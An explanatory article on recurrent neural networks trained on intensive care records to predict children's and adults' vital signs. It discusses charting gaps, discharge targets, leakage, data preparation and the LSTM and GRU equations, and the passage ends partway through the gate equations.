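# Recurrent neural networks that predict an individual patient's vital signs in intensive care

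## Vital signs, medical records and the idea of a personal prediction

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a computer model that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A hospital's digital record of a patient is such a sequence, with entries such as a heart rate at nine o'clock, a blood result at half past and a change of drug at ten. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained RNNs on intensive care records to predict a number for one patient, such as their blood pressure an hour from now or the heart rate at which a sick child will be well enough to leave. Clinicians can use these predictions because much of intensive care consists of moving a patient's measurements towards a desired level, and the published levels mostly describe healthy people.

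### What the monitor measures and what the nurse charts

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It has more nurses per patient than an ordinary ward, monitors that run day and night, and equipment and drugs that take over part of an organ's work. For example, a ventilator pushes air into the lungs, and an infused drug can keep blood pressure up by tightening the blood vessels.

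Staff monitor the patient largely through the vital signs, a set of routine body measurements. Heart rate is measured in beats per minute (bpm) and breathing rate in breaths per minute. Blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), has a systolic value (the peak during each heartbeat), a diastolic value (the lowest pressure between beats) and a mean over the whole cycle. Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Temperature is usually included.

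A bedside monitor refreshes most of these values every few seconds, but the electronic medical record (EMR), the hospital's time-stamped digital record of measurements, laboratory results, drugs and procedures, holds only a small selection of them. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 27 ventilated children at one Indiana hospital. Nurses there chart vital signs every one to two hours, while a separate system stores the monitor's output as often as every five seconds. The charted heart rate differed from the stored one by a median of 11.4 bpm, and by 87 in the worst case. Oxygen saturation agreed much better, with a median difference of 2 percentage points. The study covered only one hospital for one month, but the heart-rate gap matters because researchers often both train and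 score their models on charted values, so some of a model's apparent error will be error in the chart.

Adult records are about as sparse. In *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, Mikkelsen (2026) found a median gap of 60 minutes between nurse-charted heart rates in each of two large databases, one from a single Boston hospital and the other, eICU, from 208 American hospitals. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* reports that eICU also has values straight from the monitors, stored as five-minute medians that no person has checked. The hospital accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how many heart rates nurses charted, and the unit within it for about 4 per cent. Some hospitals may have supplied incomplete data, so Mikkelsen excluded the eight with the sparsest records, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

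The gaps between measurements also vary within one patient's record, and the reasons are informative. Much of the early work with RNNs used records from Children's Hospital Los Angeles. *Dynamic Mortality Risk Predictions in Pediatric Critical Care Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Aczon, Ledbetter and colleagues, 2017) reports gaps in these records ranging from a minute to several hours. The paper assumes that staff measure more often when something is happening to the patient and less often when the patient looks stable. *Phenotyping of Clinical Time Series with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2015), which used records from the same hospital, adds that when a variable is missing altogether, it is often because staff believed it was normal and chose not to measure it.

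Later evidence supports the assumption. Shah, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions*, compared charted blood pressures with the monitor's five-second values in 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The median share of time with high pressure for the child's age was 2.2 per cent in the monitor data and 4.4 per cent in the charts. Shah and colleagues suspect that staff chart more often during long unstable spells and miss short ones between entries. They also counted 13,936 three-minute episodes of low pressure in the five-second data, but only 3,803 with one reading every fifteen minutes. The difference in the share of time is the stronger finding, because much of the drop in episodes probably comes from the counting method, as one reading every fifteen minutes can land in only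 one of five three-minute windows.

In adults, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted death in the unit within the next twelve hours using only how often staff had taken each measurement and how many hours had no entry, without the measured values. Their AUC was 0.76. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found that, after adjustment for severity of illness, White patients had on average 11.7 temperature readings on the first day and Black patients 9.7. A network trained on the chart therefore learns patterns in the staff's judgements and habits as well as in the patient's physiology.

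### Targets, and whose normal they come from

Staff use vital signs to guide treatment. When blood pressure falls too low, the kidneys and brain receive too little blood, so a doctor gives fluid or starts a drug that raises the pressure, and must decide how far to raise it. Carlin, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Individual Physiologically Acceptable States for Discharge*, point out that clinicians often leave such targets implicit. Eytan, Goodwin and colleagues (2017), in *Heart Rate and Blood Pressure Centile Curves and Distributions by Age*, describe how clinicians either set a range by hand from their assessment of the patient or use published norms for healthy children. Official guidance gives little help with discharge. When Frankel, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria for Critical Care Infants and Children*, revised the American guidance on paediatric units, they found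 no studies that evaluated criteria for discharge.

Age norms are published ranges of vital signs for healthy people of a given age. Children need their own because normal values change quickly as they grow. The standard modern source is *Normal ranges of heart rate and respiratory rate in children* (Fleming, Thompson and colleagues, 2011), which pooled 69 studies, with heart rates from 143,346 children. The median heart rate was 127 bpm at birth, 145 at about one month and 113 at two years. Earlier ranges had little evidence behind them. Only two of the guidelines that Fleming and colleagues checked cited any source, and one American resuscitation guideline set the upper limit for ages two to ten at 140 bpm. At most ages in that range, fewer than one healthy child in a hundred has a heart rate above that limit.

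Better charts still fit intensive care patients poorly. Fleming and colleagues excluded children who needed ventilators, were under anaesthesia, had illnesses likely to affect the heart or lungs, or were known to be taking drugs with such effects. This was right for a chart of healthy children, but it excludes nearly everyone in an intensive care unit.

On the day after an operation to straighten a teenager's spine, pain, blood loss, fever and drugs can each raise the heart rate, and a rate that would look high in a healthy teenager may be acceptable. In sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the body to infection, the heart often speeds up as the blood vessels widen and blood pressure drops. Lowering either patient's heart rate to the median for healthy people their age could mean extra treatment or a longer stay for no benefit. Among the common diagnoses that Carlin and colleagues analysed separately,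 the gap between age norms and heart rate at discharge was largest in children with spine-curve disorders, and it was also large in those with sepsis.

Charts drawn from sick children come closer to describing patients in intensive care. Bae, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department*, used about 1.45 million heart rates from Korean emergency departments, though only from children without a fever. Eytan and colleagues used five-second data from 3,677 intensive care admissions in Toronto and found heart rates markedly higher than in healthy children or children on ordinary wards. But the 5th percentile of systolic pressure was close to the cut-offs in the resuscitation guidelines. The guidelines may suit very sick children, or, as Eytan and colleagues suggest, staff may have been adjusting drugs to hit those cut-offs. The curves describe children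 under treatment, not the values those children ought to have, and Eytan and colleagues decline to call them normative.

Any age-based chart also gives the same number to every child of the same age, whichever children's data were used to make it. A personal prediction uses the child's own record as well as age.

### Three kinds of prediction

Researchers predict vital signs for three purposes, which are easy to confuse because each ends in a number of bpm or mm Hg.

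Some networks predict the stable values that a patient's vital signs will reach days later. Carlin and colleagues gave a network data from a child's first twelve hours in intensive care and had it predict the child's average heart rate and blood pressure after doctors had declared the child fit to leave. Half of those children stayed more than 61 hours, so the network was often predicting a day or more ahead. It did not predict how the vital signs would change in the meantime.

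Other models use a patient's record so far to forecast readings over the next minutes or hours. How far ahead they forecast is called the forecast horizon. *Vital Signs Prediction for COVID-19 Patients in ICU* (2021) describes a simple example that uses a method other than an RNN. It covers forecasts of six vital signs one, two and three hours ahead, based on readings charted every hour or two.

The third purpose is to predict the effect of a change in treatment, such as how far the mean blood pressure will rise in the quarter of an hour after a nurse raises the rate of an adrenaline infusion. Clinicians call such a change to a running infusion a titration. The same question arises with ventilators. *Using machine learning models to predict oxygen saturation following ventilator support adjustment*, a 2019 pilot study from a Quebec children's hospital, describes models that predict oxygen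 saturation five minutes after a change of setting, though as one of three bands instead of an exact figure.

Predictions of this kind are the hardest to check, because nobody sees what the blood pressure would have done if the nurse had left the dose alone. The recorded doses can also be unreliable. For the Indiana children, Pham and colleagues found that the electronic medical record (EMR) agreed with the bedside infusion pumps only about 31 per cent of the time. They allowed the two entries to be up to a day apart, which must account for some of the disagreement.

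Other models instead predict the probability of an event, such as death or a cardiac arrest. Aczon and colleagues trained an RNN to estimate a child's risk of dying in the intensive care unit. At the twelfth hour it reached an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.863 and 0.880 for two scores in clinical use. Staff can use a high risk estimate to recognize that a child is in danger, but it doesn't give them a target heart rate, and its error can't be measured in beats per minute.

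The Los Angeles researchers predicted diagnoses and deaths before they predicted vital signs. In 2015 Lipton and colleagues trained an RNN on 10,401 stays to assign diagnoses from 13 measured variables. It narrowly beat a much simpler method that used features designed by experts (an AUC of 0.832 against 0.828). Aczon and colleagues then predicted mortality from about 300 variables in 12,020 patients, and in the same year Carlin and colleagues used the same type of network to predict heart rate and blood pressure. The journal version, *Predicting individual physiologically acceptable states at discharge* (2018), extended the work to 7,256 stays. Randall Wetzel, of the Los Angeles hospital, co-wrote the three earlier papers.

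### Training a model and measuring its error

A model here is a formula that turns patient data into a prediction. It contains adjustable numbers, from a handful to many thousands or more. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions come close to the true values for a group of past patients, the training set. A flexible model can achieve this partly by memorising the training set, so a small error on those patients is weak evidence that it will predict well for new ones.

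Researchers therefore hold back two more groups of patients, the validation set and the test set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller one. Since they keep whichever version does best there, its score on that set slightly overstates how well it predicts for new patients. They use the test set only at the end, and the error on it is the one to report. Carlin and colleagues put about 60 per cent of their patients in the training set and 20 per cent in each of the others, while Lipton and colleagues divided theirs 80, 10 and 10.

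Some children are admitted to intensive care several times. Carlin and colleagues kept all of a child's stays in the same set so that the network would not be tested on children from its training data. Such overlap is a form of leakage, in which a model is tested with information it would not have in real use.

Even a properly measured test error means little without a comparator, which is a simpler method tested on the same patients. Whether an error of 12 bpm is good depends on the comparator's error. For a discharge value, the comparator might be the age norm, or a curve of heart rate against age fitted to earlier ICU patients. For a short forecast, the natural choice is the last-value forecast, which predicts that the next reading will equal the latest one. If a patient's heart rate barely changes in an hour, the last-value forecast will be nearly right, and a network with a small error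 may have added nothing.

Two measures of error recur throughout this literature. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. Both come out in the units of the measurement. Suppose a model predicts the heart rates of three children and misses by 5, 5 and 20 bpm:

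MAE = (5 + 5 + 20) / 3 = 10 bpm

RMSE = √((5² + 5² + 20²) / 3) = √150 ≈ 12.2 bpm

Three errors of 10 bpm would have given 10 on both measures. Squaring makes the single large miss count for more, so the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and a wide gap between them means that a few patients account for much of the error. If one miss of 20 could do more harm than several of 5, the RMSE is the one to look at. (The preprint by Carlin and colleagues has a misprint here, with the division by the number of patients outside the square root. On the three errors above that would give about 7.1, less than the MAE, which is impossible. Their reported figures are consistent with the correct formula.)

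Neither measure shows whether a prediction is too high or too low. A model that always predicts 10 mm Hg too high gets the same score as one that always predicts 10 mm Hg too low, although a doctor who used their predictions as blood pressure targets would overtreat with the first and undertreat with the second.

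## Choosing the value to predict and preparing the record

An intensive care record doesn't include the heart rate at which a child is fit to leave, so researchers who want a network to predict it must first construct it. Carlin and colleagues did so from two times that the Los Angeles unit routinely recorded. Medical discharge is when clinicians judge a child ready to leave intensive care, and physical discharge is when the child leaves. Between the two, the child stays on the monitor and nurses keep charting.

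### Building the discharge-acceptable value

For each stay, Carlin and colleagues averaged the heart rates charted between medical and physical discharge, and did the same for systolic and diastolic pressure. If a child's charted heart rates in that window were 118, 124, 112 and 110, the number to predict is 116 bpm. The three averages are the child's discharge-acceptable values. (Carlin and colleagues' own name for them is "physiologically acceptable state space", or PASS.)

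The median wait was nine hours. A quarter of the children waited less than seven hours and a quarter more than 28. Carlin and colleagues kept only children who survived, had at least three readings of each vital sign in the window, and stayed at least 12 hours. That left 6,899 stays by 5,464 children between 2009 and 2016. The record held 375 variables for each time point, including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and interventions such as ventilation. The journal version, *Predicting individual physiologically acceptable states at discharge from a pediatric intensive care*, has the same number of variables and 7,256 stays by 5,632 children, collected up to 2017.

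These rules seem to have excluded about 2,600 stays, roughly a quarter of the total, from the discharge study. *The Impact of Extraneous Variables on the Performance of Recurrent Neural Network* (Laksana, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) reports 9,854 stays in the same unit between January 2009 and October 2017, nearly the same period as the journal version's. Deaths account for only about 400 of the excluded stays. The rest presumably were too short, had too few readings in the window, or had no recorded time of medical discharge.

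The training data had to exclude children who died, since they have no discharge value. But twelve hours after admission nobody knows for certain which children will survive, so a network in daily use would also predict a discharge heart rate for dying children, although its training included none. About 4 per cent of the stays that Laksana and colleagues counted ended in death.

A target built from as few as three readings is also noisy, and the noise limits how small any network's error can be. Suppose a child's heart rate varies around a steady level with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 12 bpm. If the readings are independent, the average of n of them typically misses the true level by

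12 / √n bpm

which is 6.9 bpm for three readings, 4 for nine and 2.3 for 28. A network that had worked out the child's level perfectly would still appear to be wrong by that much. Real readings an hour apart tend to resemble each other, so averaging helps less than the formula suggests. The window's place in the day matters as well. Heart rate falls during sleep, so a child who waits overnight will tend to have a lower average than one who waits through the afternoon.

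An average also hides variation. A child whose heart rate stays at 120 bpm and one whose heart rate swings between 90 and 150 can have the same target, though most doctors would consider the first more stable. Carlin and colleagues list stability and variance as topics for future work.

### What the target records

Discharge-acceptable values describe what clinicians accepted in children they had been treating, not what would have been best for those children. A child may have left with a heart rate of 130 because that rate was healthy during recovery, or because a drug was still raising it and no one was concerned. The study did not compare how children fared after leaving at different heart rates. Frankel and colleagues found no studies that evaluated discharge criteria, so there is no outside standard to check the values against either.

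The target may be partly circular, because it depends on when doctors judge a child ready for discharge. If the doctors in a unit tend to wait until a child's heart rate drops below a customary figure, the average heart rate after medical discharge will be just under that figure, and the network will learn the custom. Eytan and colleagues suspected something similar in Toronto, where the lowest blood pressures were close to the guideline cut-offs.

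How much this matters depends on how the values are used. Carlin and colleagues first wanted them as a reference point for measuring how far a child's current readings were from an acceptable state. A faithful description of what one experienced unit accepted is good enough for that. They also suggest using the values as personal treatment targets, which would require evidence that steering a child towards them helps the child.

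The length of the wait depends partly on the types of beds the hospital has. Geneslaw and colleagues studied children discharged from 108 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011. In hospitals with an intermediate care unit, a step between intensive care and the ordinary ward, children waited 3.1 hours longer to leave after doctors had cleared them. Averaging over a longer wait gives a steadier value, but it also includes measurements from later in the child's recovery. Two hospitals using the same definition could therefore get slightly different targets for identical children.

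Another weakness, which would be easy to test, is that the preprint's inclusion rules do not exclude children whom doctors discharged from intensive care too early. A child who was back two days later is a poor example of an acceptable state. There were probably few such children. In the data that Laksana and colleagues used, about 2 per cent of children returned within 72 hours, after exclusion of those who had died or moved to another hospital or ICU. At that rate, about 150 of the 7,256 stays in the journal version would be affected. Laksana and colleagues also trained an RNN to identify those children from their records at the time of discharge, and its AUC was only 0.644, so their charts can't have looked very different from everyone else's. Excluding them would probably change the average error very little, but it would make the word "acceptable" easier to defend.

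The other, possibly larger, weakness is that Carlin and colleagues scored every prediction at the twelfth hour after admission, when the record may already contain some of the readings that make up the target. For example, if a child stayed 20 hours and spent the last nine waiting to leave, doctors declared the child fit at hour 11, so the record at hour 12 includes an hour of those readings. Using them is fair, since a doctor at the bedside would have them too. But the network is then partly averaging what has already happened instead of predicting a day ahead, and the age-based comparators, which use none of the child's readings, get no such help. The prediction is also no longer needed once the child has been declared fit.

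We can't tell from the published quartiles how many children this affects. A quarter of stays lasted less than 35 hours and a quarter of waits lasted more than 28, but these need not be the same children. Carlin and colleagues describe the network's input as data from before medical discharge, which would remove the overlap, but they don't explain how that fits with a prediction at hour 12 for a child declared fit at hour eight. Repeating the comparison without any child declared fit before hour 12, or preferably before hour 24, would show whether these children affect the result.

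### From a list of entries to a table of numbers

The raw record is a list in which each line gives a patient, the name of a measurement or drug, a value, a unit and a time, but a network needs a table of numbers with no blanks. Carlin and colleagues took their method for making this table from their group's earlier papers. Ho, Ledbetter and colleagues (2017) describe the steps in full in *The Dependence of Machine Learning on Electronic Medical Record Quality*.

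The researchers first cleaned the data. With physicians, they set a minimum and a maximum for each measurement and corrected values incompatible with life. For example, they changed a charted heart rate of 1,200 bpm to 120, presumably because they thought someone had typed an extra zero. Deleting the entry would have required fewer assumptions. These limits catch only impossible values, so a heart rate of 180 typed in place of 108 would pass. The researchers also merged variables that measure the same thing, such as blood pressure from a cuff and from a line inside an artery, where this made medical sense.

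Next, they turned the list into a matrix, with a row for each time staff charted something and a column for each variable. For example, the matrix for an invented child with entries at minutes 0, 25 and 40 has three rows. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen.

| Minute | Heart rate (bpm) | Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Adrenaline (µg/kg/min) |
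|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 82 | – | – |
| 25 | 142 | – | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 40 | – | 90 | – | – |

Even in this tiny example, half of the twelve cells are blank. With hundreds of columns, most cells are.

The remaining steps are rescaling and filling. Ho and colleagues rescaled vital signs and laboratory results to z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average:

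z = (value − average in the training set) / standard deviation in the training set

They divided drug doses by an upper limit agreed with clinicians, so every dose was between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, a variable with large values, such as a platelet count in the hundreds of thousands, would outweigh one with small values, such as blood pH.

They then filled the blanks in vital signs and laboratory results by carrying the last measured value forward until a new one arrived (forward filling). If nobody measured a variable during the stay, they entered zero, which after rescaling means the training-set average. For drugs and other treatments, they filled blanks with zero, meaning no treatment.

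Suppose the training-set averages are 120 bpm, 100 mm Hg and 2.0 mmol/L, the standard deviations are 25, 20 and 2.0, and the upper limit for adrenaline is 0.5. The child's matrix becomes:

| Minute | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Lactate | Adrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.88 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The zero for lactate at minute 0 extends the rule a little. Ho and colleagues spell it out only for variables that nobody ever measured, but a blank before the first reading needs some value, and the average is the natural one.)

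Preparing the matrix this way loses information. The zero for lactate could mean that nobody measured it or that the measured value was exactly average, and the network's input doesn't distinguish between the two. The zero in the last cell of the adrenaline column is a more serious problem. It is correct if the drug was a single injection at minute 25. If the drug was a continuous infusion that the nurse had no reason to chart again, it was still running at minute 40, and the zero wrongly indicates that it had been stopped. Researchers have to repeat an infusion's dose in every row until it ends, which requires a reliable record of the end time. Pham and colleagues found a poor match between charts and infusion pumps, which suggests that such records are hard to obtain.

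The rows are also unevenly spaced. Unless the researchers add a column for elapsed time, the network processes the step from minute 0 to minute 25 the same way as the step from minute 25 to minute 40. The usual alternative is a regular grid, for instance one row per hour with the average of that hour's readings, but averaging loses detail. An hourly grid would record this child's heart rate as 146 and omit the drop from 150 to 142.

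A z-score of this kind also doesn't account for age. With one average for the whole unit, a heart rate of 150 gets the same score in a newborn, where it is ordinary, and in a 15-year-old, where it is alarming. Age is an input variable, so a network can learn to adjust for it, but learning this takes training data. In *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)*, a 2025 study from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, the researchers instead adjusted their inputs for age where suitable, calculated trends and variability in advance, and gave the models a smaller set of these prepared features. Their models estimate the chance of cardiovascular deterioration within 12 hours, so the results can't be compared directly with those for discharge values.

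### When forward filling is reasonable

Ho and colleagues justified forward filling with the same assumption that Aczon and colleagues made about charting, that staff measure less often when a patient looks stable. If so, a long gap usually means that the patient's condition changed little, and the last recorded value is still roughly right.

The argument is weaker for problems that nobody has noticed yet. In Shah and colleagues' study of children on ECMO, readings taken every fifteen minutes missed thousands of short low-pressure episodes, and forward filling replaces each of them with the last normal reading. The argument is weaker still for a daily blood test, whose value in the matrix may be 20 hours old. Forward filling also doesn't record a value's age, so a heart rate of 142 looks the same in the matrix whether it was measured a minute ago or three hours ago.

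### Gaps as information

If staff measure sicker patients more often, the pattern of missing values can indicate how sick a patient is. Laksana and colleagues tested this by predicting death in the unit from the number of measurements charted since admission, without using the measured values. The AUC was 0.66 three hours after admission, 0.76 at 12 hours and 0.81 at 24 hours. Shi and colleagues later reported consistent findings in adults.

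In the same experiments, Laksana and colleagues also trained an RNN only on random numbers that had the same timing as the real chart, with a new row whenever staff had recorded something. The network's AUC was at or below chance at the third hour, about 0.65 at the sixth and ninth, and 0.59 by the 24th. The timing of the charting was its only source of information, so it must have learned something from that. The same kind of network also predicted how many of the next 30 days a child would spend outside intensive care. Its average error was about 4.4 days, compared with 5.1 for a method that always guessed the average, but this advantage had gone by the 24th hour.

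So a network can learn from gaps even without a column that marks them. Researchers can also mark the gaps explicitly by adding a second column for each variable, with a 1 where staff measured it and a 0 where the value is filled in. In the example above, lactate would get a second column of 0, 1, 0, which shows whether a zero in the first column was measured or filled in. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel did this in 2016 with the Los Angeles records. The extra columns improved their network's diagnoses, and for some diseases the list of tests that staff had run was about as predictive as the results.

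Mikkelsen's figures on how much charting habits differ between hospitals suggest that a network which relies on them could predict poorly when it is moved to another hospital. The same could happen within one unit if its staff switch from hourly to two-hourly charting. All of these results concern diagnoses, deaths and lengths of stay, so they do not show whether gaps help to predict a heart rate or blood pressure. Gaps may well help to predict the heart rate at discharge, because they are a sign of how worried the staff are.

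### How good the record has to be

Hospitals differ in how many patients they have, which variables they record and how precisely they record drugs. Ho and colleagues imitated these differences by degrading their own data. They had 21,881 stays from 2002 to 2016, 16,706 in the general children's unit and 5,175 in the cardiothoracic unit, which treats mainly children born with heart defects. They trained on 8,404 stays in the general unit to predict, twelve hours after admission, whether the child would die in the unit. They tested on 4,176 other stays in the general unit and on all the stays in the cardiothoracic unit.

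They compared an RNN with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and with a multilayer perceptron, a neural network without memory. The last two methods use only the latest row of the matrix. The table has the AUCs for the RNN and logistic regression, each averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | RNN, general unit | Logistic regression, general unit | RNN, cardiothoracic unit | Logistic regression, cardiothoracic unit |
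|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| A tenth of the stays (840) | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.783 | 0.773 |
| Vital signs and laboratory results only | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| Drugs and interventions only | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| Drug doses reduced to yes or no | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.794 | 0.803 |
| Drugs regrouped under standard medical headings | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.752 | 0.782 |

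Training the RNN on only a tenth of the stays worsened its performance by 0.04, while applying the model trained on all of them to another unit of the same hospital worsened it by 0.12. For these models, the kind of patient mattered far more than the amount or precision of the data.

Replacing each drug dose with a yes or no made no difference to the prediction of death in the general unit. Ho and colleagues suggest that doses follow standard protocols, so the decision to give a drug carries most of the information. They also suggest that the decision alone may be enough to understand how the patient's body responds to the drug. Their experiment doesn't support that. An adrenaline infusion indicates a very sick child at almost any dose, which is enough to predict death, but a model needs the dose to predict how far blood pressure will rise when a nurse doubles it.

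Models that used treatment data also transferred poorly between units. With only drugs and interventions as inputs, the RNN scored 0.16 lower in the cardiothoracic unit than in the general unit, while logistic regression scored 0.11 lower. Ho and colleagues think that the RNN, which builds up a history of treatments, overfitted to the general unit's treatment practices. The RNN also had about fifteen times as many parameters as the multilayer perceptron, which made overfitting easier.

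### Variables the network does not need

If a record has hundreds of columns, researchers can choose the relevant ones by hand or let the network sort them out. Laksana and colleagues tested the second option by adding random variables to data with 392 real ones. They generated 1,191 random variables for each stay, so three-quarters of the input was noise. Three came from each of five standard distributions, such as the normal curve, and another three for each real variable imitated its overall distribution. They also blanked out random entries to match how often each real variable was missing.

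Skipping the painstaking choice of variables made little difference to the predictions. For deaths, the AUC fell by between 0.005 and 0.008, for example from 0.921 to 0.914 at the twelfth hour. For return to intensive care within 72 hours, it stayed at 0.644. For the number of days outside intensive care, the average error rose by at most 0.13 days, from about 3.3 to 3.5. Laksana and colleagues conclude that developers can skip this step.

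The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Random numbers have no lasting connection with the outcome, so a network trained on almost 6,000 stays, with the usual safeguards against memorising, can learn to ignore them. The troublesome variables in a real record are connected with the outcome, but only locally, such as a form that nurses in one unit fill in only for children they are worried about. Such a variable improves the network's score in the hospital that supplied the data but makes its predictions worse elsewhere, and a test with random noise would not reveal this. Ho and colleagues' results with treatment data look like an example, and they are a reason to consider which variables to include even if the network performs well with all of them in the original hospital.

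The experiment also did not include a vital sign among its outcomes. The discharge study used a similar set of variables from the same unit, so the finding probably applies to it too. With a few hundred patients instead of a few thousand, noise would be harder to ignore.

### Leakage

Leakage, in which a model receives information it would not have in real use, makes the test error too small, and researchers cannot detect it from that error alone. Most leakage occurs while researchers prepare the record.

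Information about test patients can leak into training through the way stays are divided between the two sets. The 6,899 stays in the discharge preprint came from 5,464 children, so about one stay in five was a repeat. If Carlin and colleagues had divided the stays at random instead of keeping each child's stays together, a child with two stays, one of them in the test set, would have had a 60 per cent chance of having the other in the training set. A flexible network could have memorised the child's unusual combination of diagnosis, sex and blood results along with the heart rate at discharge, and repeated that heart rate in the test.

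Dividing the data into training and test sets by child is stricter than real life in one respect, because when a child returns, the hospital has the earlier record and a model could fairly use it. But a random division by stay would put some children's later stays in training and their earlier ones in testing, so the network would be tested on a child's past after learning from that child's future. The measured error would also combine known and new children, when most users will want to know the error for new ones.

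Leakage can also enter through the filling of gaps. Go back to the invented child, whose systolic pressure was 82 at minute 0 and 90 at minute 40, with a blank at minute 25. Instead of carrying 82 forward, a researcher might draw a straight line between the two readings:

82 + (25 / 40) × (90 − 82) = 87 mm Hg

The interpolated value of 87 is probably a better estimate of the pressure at minute 25 than 82, but using it as an input invalidates the forecast because it depends on the reading at minute 40. Suppose the model must forecast that reading from the values at minutes 0 and 25, which are 82 and 87. They rise by 0.2 mm Hg per minute, and continuing that rise for another 15 minutes gives exactly the right answer, 90. The model needs no knowledge of physiology to do this, because the researcher used the answer to make the input. At a real bedside, nobody has taken the second reading by minute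 25, so the model has only the 82.

Comparing the network with a last-value forecast does not correct for the effect of interpolation. On the interpolated data, the last-value forecast would predict 87 and miss by 3. On data filled using only earlier measurements, it would predict 82 and miss by 8. Interpolation makes both methods look more accurate than they are, and it helps the network more because the network can learn to extend the interpolated line.

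Forward filling avoids this because it uses only past values. Other ways of preparing the record can still give the model information from the future. Filling the blank lactate at minute 0 with the 3.0 from minute 25 gives the model a future result and also reveals that someone was about to order the test. An hourly average used at minute 25 may include the reading from minute 40. Averages and standard deviations for the z-scores leak a little information about the test patients if they are calculated from all the patients, which is why Ho and colleagues calculated theirs from the training set alone. Each laboratory result has two times, when the nurse drew the blood and when the result came back. If the record uses the earlier time, a model tested at minute 25 may be using a result that reached the doctors an hour later.

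## How the recurrent network works and how it is trained

Aczon and colleagues justify using an RNN to read a patient's table of numbers row by row by treating the patient as a dynamical system. In this system, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and interventions all change at rates that depend on their current values. The standard step-by-step method computes each new state from the latest measurements, the time to the next step and some summary of the earlier measurements. In a recurrent network, that summary is the hidden state. Nobody can write down the formula for updating it in a sick child, so the network has to learn one during training.

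### The simplest recurrent step

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state like this:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is row t of the table and hₜ is the hidden state after that row. W and U are grids of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W, U and b at every row, so it can process a record of any length.

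Suppose the hidden state is a single number, the only input is the heart rate as a z-score, W is 1, U is 0.8 and b is 0. A child arrives with a heart rate of 150 bpm, which is a z-score of 1.2 on the same scale as before. Every later reading is exactly average, so every later input is 0.

h₁ = tanh(1.2) = 0.83

h₂ = tanh(0.8 × 0.83) = 0.58

The state falls to 0.33 by the fourth row and 0.08 by the tenth. The Los Angeles charts gain a new row about every 15 minutes (Ledbetter, Laksana and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Recurrent Neural Network Responsiveness to Acute Clinical Events*), so after two and a half hours the state retains almost nothing of the child's heart rate on admission. A prediction at hour 12 comes after about 48 rows.

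The training signal fades too. Training works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. To learn how the network should have treated the first reading, it needs to know how much the state at row 48 depends on the state at row 1. That dependence is a product with one factor for each step:

U × (1 − hₜ²)

In the example, every factor is at most 0.8. The product is about 0.05 from row 1 to row 10, and below 0.8⁴⁷, or about 0.00003, from row 1 to row 48. An error at hour 12 therefore gives training almost no information about the admission readings, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. With larger weights, the factors can exceed 1 and the product may grow out of control. Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, put the practical reach of a simple recurrent network at about 10 to 15 steps.

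### Gates

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) reduce the fading with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every row. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) credits the LSTM to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) and its forget gate to Gers and colleagues (2000). The GRU dates from 2014. In the equations, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

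| Step | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| How much old memory to keep | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | 1 − zₜ |
| How much new information to add | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z) |
| How much old state to use in the proposal | all of it | rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r) |
| Proposed new content | c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c) | h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h) |
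| New memory | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ | hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ |
| How much memory to pass on | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o), then hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | all of it |

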